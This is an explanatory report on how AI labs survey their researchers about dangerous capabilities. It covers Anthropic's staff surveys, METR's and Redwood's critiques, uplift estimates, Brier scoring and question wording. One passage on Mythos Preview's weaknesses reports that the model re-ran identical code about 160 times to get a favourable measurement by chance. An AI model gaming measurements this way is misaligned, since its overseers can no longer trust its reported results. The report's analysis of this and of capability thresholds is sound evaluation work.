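# Eliciting and combining AI lab researchers' probabilities for near-term dangerous capabilities

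## Why ask AI lab researchers, and what their probabilities mean

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting knowledgeable people to state their beliefs as probabilities or ranges. Volcanologists use it to judge whether a restless volcano will erupt, and nuclear-safety analysts have used it to estimate how a reactor's containment would hold up in a severe accident. In both fields, people have to make decisions before the data arrive. The companies that build the most capable AI models have a similar problem with dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These companies have to choose safeguards, and sometimes decide whether to continue training, with incomplete evidence. Insiders (employees with access to unreleased models or results) hold much of that evidence.

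### What insiders know

AI lab researchers can study a model weeks before most outsiders can. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had tested an unreleased model named Astra over the previous few days. The night before publication, OpenAI decided from the results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability on its scale. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was at that level, and it still had not released the model. For more than three weeks, only OpenAI and any government agencies and safety organisations it gave access to could check the finding.

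Insiders also know about upcoming models before outsiders do. OpenAI disclosed in September that it had held back some large reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) for future versions of Astra, and that it had restarted a paused one on 28 August. An employee who knew this at the time had evidence that outsiders lacked about when the next jump in capability would come.

Lab researchers also learn what AI models can do by working with them every day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied what AI agents could do inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), this required access to the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how staff used them. METR found that agents finished software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did much worse when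 the work called for strategic judgement.

Giving outsiders special access to a lab's evidence does not make that evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it. Insiders therefore have better evidence but may still be unsure of the answer, so a probability from them is more useful than a yes or no.

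### Thresholds, and why tests do not settle them

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or reassess risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised its risks. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

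Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber offence if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

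Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to being numerical. The company would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress had accelerated dramatically. "Dramatically" means double the rate of progress Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and probably harder. Because progress compounds, if a normal year brings a threefold gain in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, the year's progress is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring 81-fold progress (9 × 9).

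Even when a definition includes a number, it can be unclear whether the threshold has been met. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The threshold is two times, which falls within that interval, and Anthropic might reasonably pick a different baseline from METR's.

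A low score on a well-made formal test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability, but low scores do not last. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 to 76% in November. Once scores approach the ceiling, the test can no longer distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is far more capable.

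OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did well on that too. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. But the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so concluding from these two targets that Astra meets it is a judgement, and it may well be right.

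Automated research is even harder to test because so much of it has no answer key. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of this work for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The same models were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, so someone has to judge how much each finding should count.

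Anthropic had already reached this point with a weaker model. In its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out the AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company surveys its own staff as part of the evidence, although METR (2026) thought that one such survey showed little about the overall level of risk. Insiders' judgement is therefore already in use, but how carefully companies collect it remains an open question.

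### Probability as a degree of belief

A researcher's probability that a model will cross a threshold in 2027 expresses a degree of belief, since nobody can rerun the year many times and count how often it happens. A choice between two bets gives the probability a definite meaning. One bet pays a prize if the model crosses the threshold by June, and the other pays the same prize if a ball drawn blind from an urn of 100 is red. If the researcher is indifferent between the bets when 20 of the balls are red, their probability is 20%.

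The researcher can forecast a quantity, such as the next model's score on a test, by giving quantiles, which are values they think the true answer will fall below with stated probabilities. Suppose that in August 2025 a researcher had given 30% as the 5% quantile and 60% as the 95% quantile for November's score on OpenAI's hacking exercise. The actual score, 76%, would have fallen outside this 90% range. One miss proves little, since even an ideal forecaster's 90% ranges miss one time in ten. If half of the ranges missed, the researcher would be overconfident, meaning that their ranges were too narrow, or their probabilities too extreme, for what they knew.

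A researcher is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance come true. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. A forecaster who knows that a fifth of all such events happen, and says 20% every time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

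The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, captures both qualities. For each event, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all events, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here are two imaginary researchers, one bold and one cautious, with forecasts for the same six months:

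| Event | Happened? | Bold forecast | Squared error | Cautious forecast | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next model scores above 90% on an internal exploit test | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| Company declares its biology threshold crossed | No | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Outside testers get round the new safeguards within a month | Yes | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.70 | 0.0900 |
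| A model finishes a month-long engineering project unaided | No | 0.90 | 0.8100 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Company delays a release on safety grounds | No | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.166** | | **0.101** |

The bold researcher was closer to the truth on four of the five events but has the worse score because of one confident mistake. If the model had finished the engineering project, the bold researcher's score would have been 0.006, and the cautious researcher's would have stayed at 0.101. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Five events are far too few to tell which researcher to trust.

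The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people expect their best score by stating what they truly believe. If someone believes an event has probability *q* and states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on *p*, so the person minimises the expected penalty by stating *p* = *q*, which makes the first term zero. Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. If the organisers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a researcher who believes 20% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so but only 0.20 for saying 0%, and would therefore have an incentive to deny a risk they think is real.

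### Three different questions

Forecasts can be scored when the event will resolve by a set date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, asked about one such event in the survey behind *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The question was whether the US, the UK or the EU would, for safety reasons, block or limit an AI system's first release to the public by 2030. The experts' median answer was 50%. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released. People can dispute the first-release criterion, but it was clear enough to decide this case.

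A judgement about what a model can do now is different, because there is no set date when the answer will become known. On 6 August, Astra either met OpenAI's Critical threshold or did not, and all the uncertainty came from the evidence. "Cannot rule out" expresses such a judgement poorly, since it fits a belief of 5% as well as one of 60%. OpenAI could have asked its researchers for the probability that the company would confirm the finding by 1 September. That question has a clear answer, though it is about OpenAI's verdict and only indirectly about Astra's ability.

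The chance of a catastrophe depends on much more than capability. Someone has to misuse the model or the model has to act harmfully by itself, the safeguards have to fail, and the damage has to spread. OpenAI held on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards made it safe enough to release. These claims are consistent, whether or not OpenAI was right about the safeguards. The institute's panel also distinguished capability from catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, and at 1%, about twelve times as high, in a scenario where AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

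Insiders have the greatest advantage in judging current capabilities and events in the coming months. Their advantage should be smaller for catastrophes, which also depend on attackers, governments and public health. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of these.

### Amodei's 25% and the panel's 0.3%

Public discussion often mixes these questions up. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) places a 25% chance of human extinction "within the next few decades", from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, next to a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, from the expert panel. The two estimates cover different outcomes and periods, though side by side they look like an enormous disagreement.

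The first figure comes from a news interview with Amodei, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) gives no such time limit. The interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios explained the term as AI destroying humanity, but Amodei's quoted words don't define an event. His earlier estimates are just as vague. Fortune (2023) quoted him as putting the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) paraphrased him as giving a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use p(doom) to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The same article quotes AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure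 is 10% to 20%, calling all such estimates "a wild guess".

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered a much more specific question. It defined a catastrophe as AI killing, within a five-year period, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. A permanent loss of control in which few people died would not meet this definition, though it would presumably count as going really badly in Amodei's sense.

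The time period matters even more. Amodei's 25% is about 83 times the panel's 0.3%. The same experts gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and his figure is only five times the latter. Assuming rapid AI progress, they gave 10% by 2100, which reduces the ratio to 2.5. It is unclear whether Amodei had the whole century in mind or was assuming rapid progress. The remaining gap could come from a real difference of opinion or from the word "badly", and his answer is too vague to tell which.

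An insider's figure can be compared with the panel's if it specifies an event and a period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Extinction by 2036 would almost certainly count as a catastrophe by the panel's definition, and it would fall before 2050, so anyone who shares Hubinger's view must give the panel's 2050 question more than 10%. The median expert gave 2%, so the two disagree by a factor of at least five. Scoring will not help much to decide between them. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, forecasts of 10% and 2% will earn Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.0004, but a single outcome of that kind is very weak evidence about who judged better.

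## How AI labs survey their own staff about dangerous capabilities

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its researchers whether its latest model could do their jobs. At first, it used their answers to support the results of formal tests. Once the models could pass those tests, the answers became a large part of Anthropic's case that the models had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, have criticised how the company collected and reported the answers.

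### Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the test report released with Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, describes the first survey, which covered only four technical staff. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes, kept transcripts and estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none thought it could.

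Under Anthropic's rule, the survey would count as ruling out the capability if fewer than half of the participants believed in full automation and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Anthropic reported the count for the first condition, but for the second it gave no median and mentioned only "some productivity gains".

Four opinions are weak evidence, but in May 2025 Anthropic also had a clear test result. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of scaled-down research tasks, and Anthropic treated any score below 0.6 as strong evidence that a model could not do an entry-level researcher's job. Newer models soon passed 0.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives scores of 0.604 for Opus 4.5, 0.612 for Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that its automated research tests no longer provided evidence that models were below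 the capability threshold.

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher (an L4 at Anthropic) within three months. Respondents had to assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work through long tasks).

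Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic later acknowledged to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

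### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the most detailed public critique of such a survey. METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Its most damaging criticism is that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. If all 16 researchers had put the chance of having an automated researcher within three months at 40%, Anthropic could have published the same result as if they had all put it at 1%, even though those probabilities call for very different preparations.

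METR also doubted that the respondents were well calibrated. Its trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of respondents' guesses about how much more a model they had hardly used could do with better tools.

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR pointed out that an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even neutral conversations would have biased the result, because anyone who had understated the risk by misreading the question kept their low answer. Asking all 16 people to explain their answers would have avoided this bias.

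The survey's wording was also leading. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and it opened by telling staff that their responses would be a main input on ruling "ASL-4" (AI Safety Level 4, a stricter set of protections) in or out. The table containing the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it was appropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but that this framing could lead people to understate what the model could do.

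METR counted the small sample as a minor issue. If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and all of them had truly answered no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger sample would lower that limit, but it would not help if most of the staff misjudged the model in the same way.

Even with perfect answers, the survey could also have missed an enormous speed-up in research, because it asked about replacing a researcher. METR gave the example of models that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the overall direction. A researcher working with such a model could truthfully deny that it was a drop-in replacement.

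METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

It recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff enter any percentage. It also called for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of each person's access to the model and how long they had it. Apart from surveys, it suggested tracking metrics that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

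METR prepared two versions of the review. One assessed the report as Anthropic originally wrote it, and the other took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both in May and advised readers to use the first. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its next survey on 7 April 2026, about two weeks after METR sent it a draft list of these objections. It asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not talk to the respondents about their answers this time, though it suspected that the numbers would fall if it did, as they had for Opus 4.6.

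| Model | Staff asked | Question | First answers | After follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | Can it completely automate a junior researcher's work? | 0 said yes | None reported |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months? | 5 chose something other than "under 50%" | 15 said under 50%, 1 gave no direct answer |
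| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | Can it replace an entry-level researcher now, or within three months? | 1 said now, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | No follow-up |

The first answers hardly changed, going from five of 16 people (31%) to five of 18 (28%), although the published results suggest a sharp rise in concern, from nobody to as many as five people. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, so the survey may have been too crude to detect the difference, or the two groups of staff may have understood the question differently. With so few people, chance could also explain the similar first answers.

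Anthropic did not treat the survey as decisive and said it reached its conclusion mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Staff said the model's weaknesses included poor research taste and difficulty managing ambiguous week-long tasks and checking its own work. In one case, after optimising some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of which re-ran identical code to try to get a favourable measurement by chance.

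These examples make the conclusion more believable, but outsiders can't tell how the officer weighed them against the five worried respondents. Anthropic admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to make legible. It also wrote that it was less confident in the conclusion than for any earlier model, but didn't say how confident it was.

### What a fourfold uplift means

Labs can also survey staff about uplift, which is how much AI improves what a person or team can do compared with working without it. Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity uplift from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that outsiders could not tell what this meant, because Anthropic had not made clear what staff were asked, how long they spent on the survey or whether the company itself believed the figure.

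Suppose a researcher normally spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and AI makes her coding ten times faster. Her usual coding now takes two hours, and she spends the other 18 on extra coding projects that would have taken her 180 hours without AI. If a survey asks how much faster she codes, she can truthfully answer ten times. If it asks how many times as long the week's work would have taken without AI, the answer is 5.5, because she fitted 220 hours of work into 40. But if the extra projects are nearly worthless, AI has made her barely more useful to the company.

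Redwood preferred a measure it calls serial labour acceleration. This is how many times faster Anthropic's employees would have to think, write, code and hold meetings, without any AI assistance, for the company to be indifferent between that situation and its present one. Growing the staff by the same factor would help much less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Redwood's low-confidence guess for this measure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It thought well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the matter carefully put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If Redwood came to believe the true figure was 4, it would cut its median forecast for the time until fully automated coding from four years to about 1.3.

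The definition matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, and someone has to convert one into the other. Redwood used a simple model. If labour speeds up by a factor *L* and computing power for experiments stays the same, algorithmic progress speeds up by *L*^0.55. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress speeds up by

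(2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3.

A fourfold labour acceleration gives about 1.75 times the normal pace, while Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold acceleration gives less than 1.2 times. The threshold requires doubling the pace, which takes an acceleration of about 5.3. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. The two figures may differ because Anthropic's survey measured something much looser than serial labour acceleration, so a reported 40 might correspond to a real 5.

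Redwood's conversion is also uncertain. Redwood considered exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with these a fourfold acceleration produces 1.3 to 2.1 times the normal pace. The same survey answer could therefore put Anthropic well below its threshold or just over it.

METR wanted to survey a larger sample of employees. Redwood cared less about an unbiased sample than about finding employees who understood exactly what each kind of uplift meant and were interested in forecasting. Redwood seems right to put understanding first because the question is so easy to misunderstand, although people who enjoy forecasting AI may have unusual views about it. Redwood also wanted Anthropic to publish its view of the figure and the views of senior people such as Jared Kaplan, with precise definitions.

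The choice between median and mean can also change the result. wunan, a user of the online forum LessWrong, pointed to another Anthropic system card in which heavy users of the company's AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. These answers would pass the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, which is based on the median, but would fail one based on the mean. wunan did not believe the figures, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

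Records of actual work avoid that problem but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure, and all of them implied an uplift for researchers of more than 2x. This assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

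### The August 2026 Risk Report

Until July 2026, Anthropic's threshold required automation to accelerate AI progress dramatically. In April the company had stressed that only acceleration caused by AI counted, which mattered for Mythos Preview because its gains were above the earlier trend but Anthropic attributed them to other causes. The July wording requires only a plausible link between automation and a doubling, so someone who suspects that AI is responsible but cannot prove it would now have to treat the threshold as crossed.

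Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the first to use the new wording. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products by then, and that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic was less sure in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the unpublished version of the report. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator from the figures in this version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

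METR was right about that. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error is equally likely to go either way, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this somewhat. Still, the public statement gave no indication that the question was so close, which a stated probability would have shown.

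METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to trigger before the danger becomes severe.

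### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based its view on a much closer look than its first review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

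The public part of the evidence was mostly a benchmark trend. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others'.

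Benchmarks alone could not establish whether progress had doubled. Most of the METR team concluded that it roughly had on well-specified tasks, but they relied partly on the redacted evidence. That evidence, which Anthropic could remove without METR's consent, included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

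In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's subjective estimate of AI's share for October was about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

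Staff had also estimated their own speedup in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji. According to Brinsa, the average answer in October was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Colleagues can see emoji votes, so people may follow earlier answers, and a few enthusiasts can easily pull up the average. Anthropic also collected this figure differently from the earlier fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, so the two figures don't show that uplift tripled in between.

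Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the number more seriously. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She reasoned that if better algorithms alone have doubled the pace of AI progress, algorithmic progress must be running two to three times as fast, because part of normal progress comes from more computing power. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace for months requires an even larger labour speedup. She estimated a speedup of about ten times, close to the staff's 12.

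Cotra considered substantially higher or lower figures plausible, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Redwood's formula, which doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, would turn a twelvefold labour acceleration into almost three times the normal pace, which is at the top of the range METR thought possible. Either the staff overestimated their speedup or diminishing returns offset much of it, and the poll can't show which.

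Anthropic's own estimates moved in the same direction that autumn. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published its assessment. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

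"May imminently" is as vague as OpenAI's "cannot rule out". Someone who saw a 40% chance that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold could have agreed with the filing, with METR's judgement that a crossing in July was plausible, and even, as a best guess, with the August statement that research was not yet twice as fast. An investor or regulator who needs to prepare would learn more from the 40% estimate.

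### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind poll their researchers in a comparable way. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research as "not reached", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch gave a probability of about 31% that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of them by the end of 2027. Whether Google DeepMind's own researchers would give a higher or lower figure can't be inferred from the model card.

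OpenAI consulted experts before it decided in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but such a decision does not show how much the experts agreed. Redwood suggested that a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders at every AI company, using the same method. Answers from different companies could then be compared, which is impossible while one company asks about replacing an entry-level researcher and another publishes only whether it has reached a threshold.

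## Wording a question about a dangerous capability

Researchers at different companies can give comparable answers only if they understand a question in the same way. Decision analysts check for this with the clarity test. A question fails the test if two people who knew everything that happened, including every test result and internal email, could still disagree about the answer.

It is hard to write a question that passes the test and is still worth asking. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber offence fails because it doesn't specify how many hardened systems count as "many". "Will Astra score above 90% on ExploitBench by 1 September?" passes, but the answer is much less informative about danger.

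### Rewriting "Will the next model be dangerous in biology?"

An insider could take "the next model" to mean the next public release, the next big training run or a model that staff are already using. The organisers could specify the model with the highest score on the company's internal capability index on 31 March 2027, whether or not the company has released it. They also need a deadline, say 30 September 2027, because without one the question could never resolve to "no".

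"Dangerous" is the hardest word to replace with something observable. The organisers could ask whether the company will declare that its model has crossed its biology threshold, but the answer would then depend on executives' decisions as well as on the model. A written virology exam would be cheap to run, but a high score would not show that the model helps anyone in a laboratory. An uplift trial would test this more directly by comparing how many people succeed at a task in two groups, one with the model and one without. For safety, the task would be a harmless stand-in of similar difficulty.

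A question that uses a benchmark has to specify the version. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the top score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. But the problems change over time, so the same model could score lower on a later set.

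The participants' expertise matters too, because a model that is no help to a virologist may help a student a great deal. Anthropic's threshold refers to people with basic technical training, so science undergraduates would be a sensible choice. The question also needs to define which tools the group without the model can use. One version of OpenAI's biology threshold used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and a new model would look more helpful against those than against last year's models.

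The organisers then have to decide how much help the participants get, including how many weeks they have, what software surrounds the model and whether its safeguards are on. Finally, they need to name the judges and say what happens if nobody runs the trial. If a missing trial counted as "no", a researcher who expected the company to skip it would give a low probability for reasons unrelated to biology. The finished question might read:

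> This question concerns the model with the highest score on the company's internal capability index on 31 March 2027, released or not. In a trial ending by 30 September 2027, 200 science undergraduates with no experience of handling viruses spend up to eight weeks on the agreed stand-in task. Half of them, chosen at random, use only the internet. The others also use the model, with its biology safeguards off and the company's standard agent software. Three outside virologists who do not know which participants used the model judge success. Will the success rate be at least 10 percentage points higher in the group with the model? If no such trial ends by the deadline, the question is void.

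The question is clear but imperfect. If 20% of students succeed without the model and the model truly raises that rate by only five points, chance will still produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in five. The question also doesn't cover what the model could do for a trained biologist. Adding a second question about that would be better than making the first one vaguer.

### How much wording changes the answer

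The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the largest known effect of wording, from a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied its tournament. When asked for a percentage, respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The institute then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

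The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more. The examples could have acted as anchors, pulling people's answers towards the numbers in them. Percentages may also act as an anchor, since people rarely think of percentages far below 1%. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested the effect on those experts.

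AI researchers' answers also depend on wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and randomly assigned them different wordings. When they asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When they asked the same about every *occupation*, it reached 50% in 2116.

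An occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, so a gap of about 70 years between the answers to the occupation and task questions is surprising. The wording may not be the only cause, because the occupation question came after questions about specific jobs such as surgeon, and only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, Anthropic's question about replacing an entry-level researcher is an occupation question, and it might have got a different answer if it had listed the researcher's tasks.

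Grace and colleagues also asked the question in two formats. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would manage every task within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight.

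Their three questions about extinction show a different problem:

| What could cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

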